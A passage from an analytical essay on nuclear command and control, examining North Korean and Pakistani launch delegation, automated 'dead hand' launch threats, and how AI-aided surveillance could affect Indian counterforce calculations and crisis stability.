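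Predelegation to officers has similar drawbacks. Kim has replaced senior commanders far more often than his father and grandfather did, which suggests that he doesn't trust them much. Giving them advance permission to fire would also imply that other people are fit to make the state's gravest decision, when the system rests on the claim that only the leader is. The South Korean analysts Cha and Han (2026) judge in *북한 新헌법의 의미* ("The meaning of North Korea's new constitution") that the revised constitution mainly strengthens Kim's one-man rule.

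However, even leaders who distrust their officers sometimes delegate authority to them. Saddam Hussein, who was deeply distrustful, appears to have given subordinates advance authority to use chemical weapons if an attack decapitated his regime, according to a note in Arceneaux and Feaver's chapter. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated nuclear authority in some circumstances.

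A prepared order would let Kim avoid most of these problems. He would keep sole control and issue the order to his commanders only when he feared he was about to die or lose contact with them. He would not have to give anyone the status of an heir. But he would have to act in time, and once he was dead nobody would have clear authority to limit the attack or end the war. His enemies might also doubt that the order would get through, and so try to kill him anyway. If Kim shared that doubt, he would have a reason to use his weapons early, while he could still give the command himself.

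Kim could also adopt a mixed arrangement, described in the 2022 article, in which front-line units could fire short-range weapons under stated conditions while he kept strict control of the missiles that can reach Japan, Guam and the United States. This would protect his most valuable weapons from misuse, but it would give the most freedom to the crews nearest South Korea, who would be under the heaviest attack in a conventional war and might understand the least about what was happening.

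Because Kim distrusts possible rivals, the most plausible peacetime arrangement is an order prepared in advance. He would probably give wider permission to fire only if a crisis convinced him that he might not survive it.

### Letting a machine carry out the threat

A ruler who trusts neither his deputies nor his generals might consider giving launch authority to a computer. The Soviet Union came close to doing this with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on, its sensors checked for the radiation, tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion. If they detected one and communication with the leadership had been lost, the system passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

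Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether full automation would make nuclear threats more effective. They start from the strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that in a game of chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Nuclear threats are often hard to believe because carrying them out would invite retaliation, but a computer won't take retaliation into account unless someone programs it to.

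Respondents in the experiments read about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read that he had explicitly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version of the threat Putin kept control of the launch, while in the other an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected NATO's action. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would fire a nuclear weapon, and said whether Britain should use missiles or strike aircraft despite the threat.

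Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 British citizens in September 2023 and about 1,060 more in February 2024. In the second survey, they removed a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, which made the two threats more alike. In October 2024, they presented both threats, in random order, to 117 members of the British parliament.

In the first survey, automation raised the estimated chance of a Russian nuclear strike by 12.3 percentage points and the share strongly opposed to crossing Putin's line from 10.9% to 20%. In the second survey, automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. The politicians, by contrast, thought a strike about equally likely with automation (39.1%) and without it (38.5%), but were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing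 the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have seen automation as a better excuse to give voters.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) name fear of decapitation as a reason a weaker nuclear state might automate nuclear launch. They write that a government might also be tempted to bluff, since it could claim to have such a system and refuse to let anyone inspect the software. They think the claim may be more believable from an autocrat known to distrust his army, a description that fits Kim well.

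The experiments are only indirect evidence about North Korea. The respondents were British, and the hypothetical threat came from a country with thousands of warheads that was trying to keep conquered land. In the scenario, British and American intelligence had also confirmed that the system was switched on, an assurance Seoul would be unlikely to get. The experiments tested how people respond to a threat, so they can't show whether Kim would automate firing orders or whether North Korean sensors could distinguish an attack from an accident.

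Automation might also matter less in Kim's case, because people may already believe that a dying regime would fire, or it might matter more, because it would stop a successor from holding back. The study didn't test a threat to avenge a leader's death. It does offer some support for the cheaper tactic of writing "automatically" into a published law without building an automatic system, leaving enemies unsure whether one exists.

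### How a claim could lead to a launch

Suppose North and South Korean ships exchange fire in the disputed waters west of the peninsula. During the standoff, an official in Seoul tells reporters that AI now lets the allies track every North Korean launcher. The system might be real or half-finished, or the official might be bluffing to restrain Kim. Han has proposed a similar system, a "kill web" that would link satellites, drones and recognition software and nearly eliminate the delay between seeing a launcher and striking it.

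Kim can't check the claim. Moving the launchers out of their bases is still his best protection if the claim is false, but if it is true, the allies will follow them wherever they go, and he can avoid losing his deterrent only by firing first or by making sure that someone fires later. Because he isn't sure, he orders crews to collect warheads and disperse, and authorises the command organisation to act if it loses touch with him. This delegation can't deter anyone if he keeps it secret, but announcing it gives the allies a reason to strike before the warheads reach the crews.

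If allied sensors detected convoys leaving the storage sites, that might be enough to justify an attack under Kill Chain, South Korea's preemptive strike plan. South Korean aircraft would take off, and North Korean crews would switch off their radios to avoid being traced.

Then a missile commander in the mountains loses his link to Pyongyang. Perhaps the allies have bombed the leadership, or perhaps they have hit a radar site that shared a cable with it. The cause could also be jamming, a fire or an old generator. Let s be the chance he gives to a strike on the leadership that day. Suppose such a strike would cut his link 90% of the time, and that innocent causes cut it on 10% of crisis days. After the link fails, the chance that a strike has happened is

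$$\frac{0.9s}{0.9s+0.1(1-s)}$$

If he thought the chance of a strike was 1% that morning, the silence raises it to about 8%. If he thought it was 10%, the silence raises it to 50%. The official's claim could explain why he started at 10% rather than 1%, because an officer who believes the enemy can see every launcher has more reason to expect an attack. If he then hears of an explosion near the capital, and such a report is ten times as likely if there has been a strike, the 8% becomes about 48% and the 50% becomes about 91%. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the gap comes entirely from his earlier belief, which may rest on a false claim.

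What a commander who is cut off may do next depends on which arrangement Kim has chosen. If Kim has issued a prepared order, the commander has his targets and only has to judge whether the condition for firing has arisen. If authority has passed to the command organisation, he should wait for its instructions, but if he hears nothing, he can't tell whether its members are dead, undecided or also cut off. If Kim has delegated authority in advance to commanders at this level, the commander decides for himself whether to fire.

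If the North Korean commander waits, he could lose the launcher, and if Kim is alive he may have to explain why he ignored a law that requires an immediate strike. If he fires by mistake, he would start a nuclear war that his country would probably not survive. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. But Petrov only had to decide whether to alert his superiors, while the North Korean commander would have to decide whether to fire a loaded missile, possibly with no superiors left to ask.

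Most versions of this crisis would end without a launch. Kim might leave the warheads in storage, the allies might hold their fire, the link might come back, or the commander might wait. Arceneaux and Feaver note that no regional nuclear power has had an accidental or unauthorised launch, but that record is better evidence about custody in peacetime than in a crisis like this one. The false claim in the example does harm early in the crisis by encouraging Kim to put live weapons on the road and making his officers expect the worst.

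### Pre-emption and a South Korean bomb

If Kim's death could release the surviving missiles, South Korea can't safely kill him unless it destroys nearly all the launchers at the same time. This risk ought to make South Korea's leaders more reluctant to strike him early in a crisis, which is presumably what North Korea wants. But it also gives them a reason to attack the launchers sooner, before the crews have warheads and permission to fire. Jun warned in APLN's comparison of the laws that both Koreas now plan to strike first if the other seems about to attack, which makes both mistaken and intentional nuclear use more likely.

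South Korea could reduce the danger by not attacking Kim or his communications early in a war, so that someone could still order North Korean crews to stop. But a government in Seoul would find it hard to give up the threat to kill him, because it is one of the few threats a country without nuclear weapons can make against him. When North Korea announced the law in 2022, South Korea's defence ministry promised an overwhelming response to any nuclear attack.

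Han recommends adding to the threat against North Korea. Besides the AI kill web, he wants the United States to keep missile submarines near Korea for long periods or return tactical nuclear weapons to the peninsula, with South Korean aircraft able to carry them if both governments agree. A working kill web would leave Kim with fewer missiles to fire, but years of public talk about building one might push him towards predelegation, which is quicker and cheaper than digging new tunnels.

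The same fears contribute to South Korea's debate over whether to build its own bomb. Jun wrote that the 2022 law had set off heated debate about a South Korean bomb and its alternatives, including the return of American nuclear weapons, NATO-style nuclear sharing, and acquiring the means to build a bomb quickly if needed. Supporters of a national bomb can point to the "decoupling" that Kim's ICBMs are meant to achieve. Han proposes using the growing support for a bomb as leverage to persuade the United States to station nuclear forces visibly in or near South Korea.

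The British surveys are weak evidence that North Korean threats could add to that support. In the first survey, support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons was higher after explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, than after the vague warning. But keeping nuclear weapons is a smaller step than building them, and South Koreans have lived with such threats for years, so the effect may not carry over.

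A South Korean bomb might make Kim more careful about deliberately starting a nuclear war. It would do much less to restrain an officer who thought war had already begun and he had orders to retaliate. South Korea's first arsenal would also be small, probably kept at a few bases that North Korean missiles could reach within minutes. Seoul would have to decide how far to trust its own officers with the weapons.

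## Pakistan: what India could find and hit

Unlike South Korea, India already has nuclear weapons that it could use to disarm Pakistan. The two countries' arsenals are almost the same size, but India's much larger economy can pay for many more satellites, missiles and interceptors. Pakistani planners worried about an Indian disarming strike before AI was part of the debate, and claims about AI add to that fear.

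### Where Pakistan keeps its weapons

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, estimate that the stockpile has stayed at about 170 warheads since 2023 and could reach about 200 by the late 2020s. They are less confident in these figures than in those for most other nuclear states, because Pakistan has never disclosed the size of its arsenal. It has enough weapons-grade uranium and plutonium for somewhere between 308 and 569 simple warheads, but too few launchers to use that many.

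All of Pakistan's land-based missiles travel by road. Pakistan appears to have six types of ballistic missile in service, along with a cruise missile called Babur. The shortest-range ballistic missile can reach about 60 kilometres, and the longest between 1,500 and 2,000. In 2020 American intelligence estimated that Pakistan had "fewer than 50" launchers for each of the two longest-range types, the Ghauri and the Shaheen-II. The Ghauri is easier to destroy before launch than the newer missiles because it burns liquid fuel. All the launchers can probably fire conventional missiles too, as many of North Korea's can.

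Kristensen and colleagues used commercial satellite images to identify six bases that may hold nuclear-capable missiles, and think there may be two or three more.

| Garrison | Distance from India | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| Gujranwala | About 60 km | Probable launchers for short-range battlefield missiles |
| Pano Aqil | 85 km | Babur and Shaheen-I launchers, with garage space for about 50 vehicles |
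| Akro | About 145 km | Babur launchers, with room for 12, above an underground facility |
| Sargodha | – | Babur and Shaheen-II launchers, some probably for training, and at least 10 tunnel entrances |
| Dera Ghazi Khan | – | A Shaheen-II launcher without its missile |
| Khuzdar | Farthest of the six | Launchers that may be for Ghauri or Shaheen-II |

If independent researchers can draw up this list, India certainly can. On an ordinary day, much of the missile force sits at eight or nine places that India probably knows. The warheads may be harder to find. A former head of Pakistan's missile complex said in 2013 that Pakistan stored each warhead in three or four parts, at three or four locations.

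The aircraft most likely to carry nuclear weapons are old French-built Mirages based at Masroor, near Karachi, and Rafiqui, in Punjab. Pakistan's American-made F-16s may once have had a nuclear role, but Kristensen and colleagues do not count them now because the evidence is too weak.

Pakistan has no nuclear weapons ready for use at sea. It tested a submarine-launched version of Babur in 2017 and 2018 and has announced no launch since. The missile would go on diesel-electric submarines, because Pakistan has no nuclear-powered ones. The missile's range is only 450 kilometres, so a submarine would have to leave Pakistani waters to threaten a major Indian city. Until the missile enters service, Pakistan can't count on weapons at sea if an attacker finds the ones on land.

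### A long border and a short flight

Pakistan is long and fairly narrow, and India lies along most of its eastern side. Several garrisons and the people who would order a launch are close enough to the border for a ballistic missile to reach them within minutes. The headquarters of all three armed services and of the Strategic Plans Division, which runs the nuclear forces, are within 150 kilometres of India. Pakistan's size partly offsets this by making its launchers much harder to hunt from the air than North Korea's.

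Pakistan also has reason to fear the United States. The Pentagon reportedly drew up plans to seize Pakistani nuclear weapons if the government lost control of them, though Pakistani officials have repeatedly insisted that the weapons are secure. In December 2024 Jon Finer, a senior White House official, warned that Pakistan was on course to build missiles that could reach the United States. A raid to seize Pakistan's weapons or a strike to destroy them would first require locating every weapon. The United States is better able to do this than India because it has more satellites and better AI, but it has much less reason to act on the information.

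### Why a disarming strike might tempt India

In *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019), Clary and Narang argue that terrorism led to India's interest in counterforce. India has lost more than 30,000 civilians and security personnel to militant violence over thirty years, and it accuses Pakistan of backing militants. India's army is stronger than Pakistan's, but a serious invasion might provoke a nuclear response. After gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008, India decided against a military reprisal. Three years later, Pakistan tested a short-range nuclear missile meant for use against invading troops.

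India officially threatens massive retaliation for any nuclear attack, even one on its soldiers inside Pakistan. Many analysts doubt that an Indian leader would kill millions of Pakistani civilians in reply to one explosion on a battlefield. But if India replied with a single small weapon, Pakistan could still destroy Indian cities with its long-range missiles. Clary and Narang estimate that Pakistan had perhaps several dozen of these longer-range weapons. Destroying them all at once could seem attractive to India, because it could then fight whatever conventional war it liked.

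Several Indian officials have hinted at this. Shivshankar Menon, national security adviser until 2014, wrote in a 2016 memoir that Pakistani use of battlefield nuclear weapons would free India to undertake a "comprehensive first strike". He also described a grey area in which India might strike first if it were certain an enemy was about to launch. In 2019 B. S. Nagal, a retired general who had commanded India's nuclear forces, called for surveillance that would let India detect, track and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons in real time, day and night and in all weather. Manohar Parrikar, then defence minister, asked in 2016 why India should bind itself to no first use, though he said this was a personal opinion.

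Menon and Nagal wrote after leaving office, and analysts disagree about how much weight to give their words. A Stimson Center commentary replied that India has always had nuclear hawks, mostly retired officers but also some defence scientists. Narang had anticipated this objection in 2017 remarks published by South Asian Voices, in which he distinguished the two men from the usual frustrated retirees. Menon had helped run the nuclear arsenal, and nobody in government corrected him. That makes him a good source on what senior officials have discussed, but it doesn't show that India has a plan.

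The weapons and sensors that India was buying are stronger evidence. Clary and Narang compared what it had in 2003 with what it had in 2018:

| | 2003 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | 30–40 | 130–140 |
| Smallest detail visible to its best camera satellite | 5.8 m | 0.65 m |
| Smallest detail visible to its own radar satellites | None in orbit | 1 m |
| Longest-range surveillance drone | 300 km | 1,000 km |
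| Land-based missiles sealed in canisters, ready to fire | No | Yes |

A camera with a resolution of six metres can pick out an aircraft hangar, and one with a resolution of 0.6 metres can distinguish types of missile. Drones matter more for tracking, because a satellite soon passes out of range. In one scenario that Clary and Narang describe, a drone circles above a suspected storage site with a radar that detects moving vehicles. When a truck leaves, the radar images it in detail as it moves, and the drone follows it. AI would be useful here because software could watch many such sites at once and alert an analyst only when something shaped like a launcher drove out. But Pakistan's fighters and its Chinese-made air defences could shoot the drone down.

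India once stored its warheads and missiles apart, but former officers told Narang that some missiles now stand ready to fire within minutes or even seconds. Pakistan may no longer get the warning it could once hope for while Indian crews assembled the weapons.

### How much depends on missile defence

India would not have to find every Pakistani missile if it could shoot down the few it missed. Suppose, as Clary and Narang do, that India could destroy 90% of Pakistan's longer-range weapons and that about five survived, which implies a force of 50. The formula from the first section, with one missile per launcher, gives the chance that none of the survivors reaches India:

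| Share of surviving missiles that Indian defences stop | Chance that nothing lands |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| 75% | 28% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99.8% | 99% |

*Illustrative figures for 50 launchers, each with a 90% chance of being destroyed.*

The last row uses a claim by India's defence research agency, which once said that its planned two-layer missile defence system would have a 99.8% chance of hitting its target. Clary and Narang treat the number as barely credible, and they judged in 2019 that India's defences were far from able to stop five warheads. But a leader who believed the agency would think a disarming strike almost safe.

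### What India has added since

India has fielded the Agni-V, a missile that can carry several warheads and aim each at a different target, according to Kristensen and Korda. They think India may also have begun keeping a few warheads on a submarine at sea in peacetime. Aqeel Akhtar writes in *Managed Stability to Competitive Deterrence*, an article in an Islamabad institute's journal, that India has had Russian S-400 air and missile defences in service since 2022 and added a third missile submarine to its fleet in April 2026.

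Khan (2026), a researcher at the same institute, the Center for International Strategic Studies, calculates that India could now keep as many as 72 warheads ready to fire, with 24 on eight Agni-V launchers and 48 on the three submarines. This is an upper limit because it assumes that all three submarines are loaded at the same time, and navies usually have at least one in port. SIPRI estimates that India has actually deployed 12 warheads.

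Multiple warheads help an attacker because one missile can hit several bases. The victim's missiles are also more tempting targets if they carry several warheads. Pakistan is developing a multiple-warhead missile, the Ababeel, to get past Indian defences. If it carried four warheads, India could eliminate all four by destroying one truck.

Public evidence about India's military AI is much thinner than the evidence about its missiles. Aqeel Akhtar writes that India is using AI to process satellite and sensor data faster, which would help it identify targets and shorten the time between a decision and a launch. He cites another analyst's commentary and gives no test results or performance figures. India may well be doing this, as most large armed forces are, but his article doesn't show that Indian software can distinguish a Shaheen launcher from other Pakistani traffic.

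### India's answer

India's official position is that it would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation. It has not changed the doctrine it published in 2003, and Menon himself concluded that declaring no first use serves India's interests. Defence Minister Rajnath Singh said in 2019 that India had kept to the policy so far but that what happened in future would depend on circumstances. Pakistani writers quote his remark about the future more often than his statement that India had kept to the policy.

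The exception Menon described would allow a strike only when a Pakistani launch was about to happen. That would be late in a crisis, when Pakistan would probably have already moved its launchers out of the garrisons. A surprise attack in peacetime would be far more likely to succeed, but none of these Indian officials has argued for one.

India can also point to China, which has more than three times as many warheads and is adding more. Kristensen and Korda find that over the past decade India has put more of its resources into longer-range weapons that seem meant for China. Clary and Narang accept that China explains the long-range missiles but argue that it can't explain the accurate shorter-range ones or much of the surveillance and missile defence. They noted, for example, that India's first submarine missile could fly only 750 kilometres, far enough to reach Pakistan from Indian waters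 but not any large Chinese city. That example is somewhat weaker now that India is, as Khan reports, introducing a submarine missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres.

Two other explanations would make India's intentions less alarming. Its scientists may be building accurate missiles because they can, with little direction from politicians, or the talk of first strikes may be a bluff to make Pakistan overspend. Clary and Narang think both are unlikely, partly because a country with a tight defence budget wouldn't keep paying for such weapons without a purpose. Neither would reassure Pakistan much, because it has to plan for what India could do with the missiles. Any missile that can reach Beijing can also reach Islamabad if fired on a higher or lower path.

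### Counting India's warheads

Clary and Narang conclude that India almost certainly could not disarm Pakistan in 2019 and might never be able to. Much of their case is a count of targets. Pakistan's air force has eleven main flying bases, and two warheads on each would use 22. Another 24 runways are long enough for any of its ground-attack aircraft, and 43 shorter ones might be long enough for a Mirage. One warhead on each of these runways would bring the total to 89 warheads, not counting any for the motorways from which Pakistani pilots practise flying.

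India would also need warheads for the mobile launchers. According to the calculation in the second section, destroying a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour takes two warheads if the attacker can strike within five minutes of last seeing it. Fifty launchers would therefore take 100 warheads, bringing the total to 189. India has about 190, so it would have almost none left for China or for the tunnels, which it would not yet have hit. If the delay were ten minutes, the launchers alone would take 250.

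This count overstates the difficulty for India in some respects. Launchers keep to roads, Indian intelligence might rule out many of the airfields, and conventional missiles could crater some of the runways. But the count also assumes that India finds all 50 launchers and that nothing misfires, which understates the difficulty. Pakistan could also add dummy launchers, and India might have to use warheads on tunnels that turned out to be empty.

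Simple precautions also reduce the damage each warhead does. An American study from the 1950s found that parking bombers around the edge of an airfield, instead of in the middle, cut the losses from a 40-kiloton explosion from 80% to 22%. India could respond with a more powerful weapon, but it would kill far more people. Clary and Narang used an online blast simulator to estimate the deaths at Mushaf air base, beside the city of Sargodha. A 10-kiloton bomb in the centre might kill fewer than 35,000 people, while one large enough to destroy aircraft at the edges would kill nearly 400,000. Explosions near the ground at sites closer to the border would also send fallout into India.

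AI can help India with only part of this list. It might shorten the delay before a strike, which would reduce the warheads needed per launcher, or show that a particular airfield was empty. But it can't give India more warheads, and the 89 needed for airfields, the largest part of the count that doesn't depend on tracking, are already close to half the arsenal.

### The strikes of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked what it called terrorist sites across the border. The fighting escalated, with both sides using missiles, drones and artillery, until a ceasefire on 10 May that the United States helped arrange. Almost 70 people died. Kristensen and Korda write that Indian conventional weapons struck air and missile bases that analysts associate with nuclear missions,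 though both governments took steps to keep the conflict conventional.

Pakistan's repair contracts place some of the damage at Masroor, where the Mirages are based, at two other air bases, and on the runway at Sargodha. These were fixed targets with published coordinates, and hitting them required accurate missiles and a way past the air defences. The war therefore supports the half of the counterforce argument about hitting targets once they are located. It also suggests that India could leave some airfields to conventional missiles, which would free nuclear warheads for other targets. The war offers no evidence about whether India could find launchers, because there is no public sign that it looked for any.

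It is less clear what happened at the Kirana Hills, which are part of the Sargodha complex. Pakistan ran nuclear weapons experiments there in the 1980s and may now store missiles or warheads in the tunnels. Videos from local people suggest at least one explosion during the fighting, although it doesn't seem to have hurt anyone or damaged anything. An Indian air marshal said that the air force had not targeted the site and did not know what was there. Kristensen and colleagues note that both governments played down the incident, and they think the explosion may have been unintentional.

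Kimball (2026) goes much further in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warning that autonomous weapons with AI-aided targeting could attack nuclear sites and provoke nuclear retaliation, and adding that India launched such an attack in 2025. He cites no source for this claim about India, and it conflicts with India's denial. The repair contracts support a weaker claim, that Indian missiles hit bases near places where Pakistan may keep nuclear weapons. They don't show whether AI chose the targets.

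An accidental strike beside a nuclear store would hardly reassure Pakistan. Indian weapons would still be accurate enough to threaten such sites, and they could also hit one by mistake. India had already fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan by accident in 2022. In a worse crisis, a Pakistani commander who saw those videos would have only minutes to work out whether the strike was deliberate.

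### What Pakistanis say about AI

Rabia Akhtar, a professor at the University of Lahore who speaks for herself and not the government, lists AI-enabled surveillance among the pressures on Pakistan's deterrent in *Stability under Pressure* (2026), alongside drones, accurate missiles, missile defence and cyberattacks. She expects AI-enabled surveillance to speed up crises and leave leaders less time to check a report before acting on it. She argues that as India's counterforce options grow, Pakistan's credibility will depend on being able to retaliate even after heavy damage, which pushes it to disperse, move and conceal its weapons.

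She does not say that India can already find the launchers. She documents a different effect of AI from May 2025, when fabricated images and videos made it harder to know what had happened. She thinks this confusion makes rumours of attacks on nuclear sites dangerous, and she wants faster official fact-checking and better lines of communication with India. She also wants stronger conventional forces, so that Pakistan has less need to rely on nuclear threats.

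Aqeel Akhtar connects AI to a disarming strike more directly. He argues that better missiles combined with AI-enabled surveillance show India moving from retaliation towards counterforce. The article is openly hostile to India, and its evidence for India's intentions is largely the same statements that Clary and Narang collected. Its most useful point doesn't depend on those intentions: "Perceived vulnerability can be as destabilizing as actual vulnerability." Khan fears a similar loss of nerve in a crisis and suggests that Pakistan could consider launch on warning, but he bases this on the higher readiness of India's missiles and doesn't mention AI.

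Senior military figures have been less specific. Dawn's *Reimagining deterrence, 28 years after Chagai* (2026) reports that Nauman Zakaria, the general who leads Pakistan's new conventional rocket force, told a security conference in Singapore that emerging technologies were creating "new vulnerabilities" and leaving less time for decisions. Zamir Akram, an adviser to the Strategic Plans Division, told the newspaper that conventional and nuclear weapons were becoming harder to keep apart, which could make escalation faster. Neither man mentioned AI in these remarks or said that Pakistan's launchers were in danger.

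Pakistan can sound just as confident about its own reach. Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who advises its nuclear command authority, said in 2023 that there was "no place for India's strategic weapons to hide". He was talking about the range of Pakistan's missiles, not its ability to track targets, but an Indian planner might miss that distinction.

The size of Pakistan's arsenal doesn't yet reflect the alarm these writers describe. Clary and Narang expected fear of Indian counterforce to drive an arms race, and cited estimates that Pakistan might have as many as 250 warheads by 2025. The current estimate is 170. Pakistan may be short of money, or less frightened than its analysts, or the outside estimates may be wrong. It may also have decided that building more warheads is a poor way to protect its arsenal from better sensors. Rabia Akhtar says its modernisation is meant less to enlarge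 the arsenal than to make sure enough of it survives. Much of that effort would go into shelters, decoys and crew training, which are far harder for outsiders to count than warheads.

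## Pakistan: dispersal and delegated firing in a crisis with India

Shelters and decoys protect a launcher only after it has left its garrison, and the launcher can't retaliate until it has a warhead. Pakistan appears to keep its launchers and warheads apart in peacetime. In a crisis, its leaders would have to decide when to bring them together and how much control to give the crews.

### Who gives the order

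Formally the decision belongs to the National Command Authority, a body of ministers and military chiefs that the prime minister chairs. Feroz Hassan Khan (2019), a retired Pakistani brigadier, describes how it works in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*. (He is unrelated to the Khan who counted India's ready warheads.) One of its committees, with the foreign minister as deputy chair, controls the deployment and use of nuclear forces in crises and war. The Strategic Plans Division, the Authority's secretariat, plans operations, looks after storage, controls the movement of weapons and passes on any order to fire.

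Civilian control has often been weak in practice. According to Feroz Khan, the military has effectively run the command system since 1977, regardless of who held office.

A constitutional amendment in November 2025 strengthened the army's position further. It abolished the chairman of the joint chiefs, the officer to whom the Strategic Plans Division had answered, and created the post of chief of defence forces, which goes to the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir. It also created the post of commander of the National Strategic Command to oversee the nuclear forces. General Aamer Raza took that job in July 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026). The prime minister appoints the commander on the army chief's recommendation, and no court may review the choice.

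Observers differ on how much this changes. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) predicted that Munir would have full command of the Strategic Plans Division. Dawn's *Military overhaul* (2025) noted that the National Command Authority remained intact under a civilian chairman, although the balance within the armed forces had tilted towards the army.

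In August 2026, parliament made a less noticed change to the law on the National Command Authority. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) replaces the joint chairman with the army chief throughout the law. Feroz Khan had interpreted the old law as letting the prime minister delegate all or some of the authority's powers to the joint chairman or to the head of the Strategic Plans Division. If he was right, the prime minister may now delegate them to Munir. That would give Pakistan a legal route to delegation much like the one North Korea wrote into its constitution, though there is no public sign that any prime minister has used it.

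Orders might pass faster under the new arrangement, because one command is to replace three separate service commands. But the arrangement also depends more on one man, Munir, who is army chief, head of the armed forces and possibly the prime minister's chosen delegate. An attacker who killed him would leave all of these roles vacant at once.

### What Pakistan keeps apart

Samar Mubarik Mund, a former missile official, said in 2013 that Pakistan kept its warheads in parts at separate sites. Kristensen and colleagues quote him as saying that technicians put them together "only at the eleventh hour". In 2019, Feroz Khan described a less strict arrangement, in which crews train with their launchers in the garrisons during peacetime while the Strategic Plans Division guards the warheads in separate storage.

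Mund's description may no longer hold, and it may never have covered every weapon. American intelligence has listed the short-range Nasr missile as deployed since 2013, and Pakistan calls it a "quick response system", which is hard to reconcile with a warhead kept in four pieces. In 2024 Kidwai, the National Command Authority's adviser, spoke of an "operationally ready nuclear capability".

Both men had good reason to slant their accounts. Pakistan had spent years answering foreign fears that militants might steal a bomb, and it would help a Pakistani official calm those fears to describe the warheads as being in pieces. Kidwai was warning India, so it suited him to make them sound ready. "Ready" might also mean only that crews have practised assembling the weapons quickly. Pakistan probably still keeps warheads away from launchers in peacetime, but it is much less certain that it keeps them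 in parts.

### From storage to the hiding place

Storing a warhead's parts separately protects it well against theft but poorly against missiles. Suppose a warhead needs parts from three sites, and each site has an independent 70% chance of surviving an attack. The chance that all three survive is only 34%. Assembling the warhead avoids this problem and gives Pakistan a weapon it can fire. But a complete weapon could be stolen, and assembly removes the simplest obstacle to unauthorised use. Assembly also requires vehicles and specialists to travel between sites that an enemy may be watching.

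Next the warheads go to the launchers, and the launchers leave their garrisons. This is the largest gain in survivability, since India can no longer destroy them by hitting eight or nine known bases. It is also when the force is easiest to notice. Suppose Pakistan sends out 40 convoys, and India has the same independent chance of spotting each one:

| Chance of spotting each convoy | Chance of spotting at least one | Chance of spotting all 40 |
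|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | near 0 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | near 0 |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 13% |

*Illustrative figures.*

With sensors that detect only one convoy in 20, India would have no hope of disarming Pakistan, but it would very probably learn that something was moving. Surveillance can therefore alarm India long before it is good enough to make a disarming strike possible.

Convoys on public roads are also more exposed to theft than bunkers. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the US Defense Intelligence Agency reported in 2018 that Pakistan was improving its nuclear security and understood the threat from extremists. But a guard force large enough to protect a few storage sites may be too small to accompany dozens of trucks.

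Once the launchers are hidden, an attacker has to search the countryside for them. But the crews now have complete weapons, live in the field and may go days without sleep or reliable news. An accident is more likely there than in a storeroom, and help is farther away.

The last problem is communications. *Pakistan's Tactical Nuclear Weapons and Their Impact on Stability* (Ahmed 2016) reports that Adil Sultan, formerly of the Strategic Plans Division, has said an automated system lets the national command centre follow all strategic weapons around the clock. That is reassuring about control, but if the launchers have to report by radio, India might intercept each report. If they stay silent, headquarters can't be sure where they are or whether they would hear an order to stop. Software that sorts intercepted signals would make this choice harder, because even brief transmissions that human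 analysts might overlook would become dangerous.

Feroz Khan thinks Pakistan would accept these dangers in a war, because it would put the survival of its weapons ahead of their safety.

### Moving early

Pakistan could limit these drawbacks by waiting until war looked certain, but better Indian surveillance makes waiting riskier. Launchers can leave late and still disappear if India watches their garrison only now and then, but a drone already circling above the gate can follow them to their hiding places. The best time to leave is therefore before India has turned its sensors on the garrisons, at the first sign of trouble or even earlier. Pakistan might move its launchers early merely because it suspects that Indian AI could follow them.

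If Pakistan disperses its weapons earlier in a crisis, it will probably disperse them more often. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood 2026), an account of India's approach, counts six conflicts and crises since the nuclear tests of 1998. Pakistan might have judged one or two of them grave enough for a late dispersal, but a rule of dispersing at the first sign of trouble could have led it to do so in all six. If each dispersal carried a 1% chance of a stolen weapon, a serious accident or a fatal misunderstanding, the chance of at least one such event over six dispersals would be about 6%.

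India would have trouble telling a precaution from preparation for an attack, because crews collect the same warheads and take the same roads for both. Pakistani officers might consider it less threatening to send the convoys out before any fighting starts, but the early departure could alarm an Indian analyst more. When Menon wrote about striking first, he had in mind a case where India was certain that a launch was coming. Seeing forty convoys wouldn't make an Indian leader certain, but a frightened one might believe he was close to it.

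The Indian leader would also know that the chance to destroy Pakistan's launchers in their garrisons was slipping away. If 20 of 50 launchers had left, striking at once could destroy most of the remaining 30, while a day later there might be none left in the garrisons. The 20 already dispersed could still destroy Indian cities, so striking would be a terrible gamble unless India thought Pakistan was going to fire anyway.

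### Nasr and the case for delegation

Delegation is hardest to avoid with the Nasr missile. Pakistan first tested it in 2011 to deter what it calls India's "cold start" plan, a quick invasion by eight or nine brigades that would stop short of provoking a nuclear war. Each truck carries four missiles with a range of 60 to 70 kilometres, which can reach only an invading army or its bases near the border.

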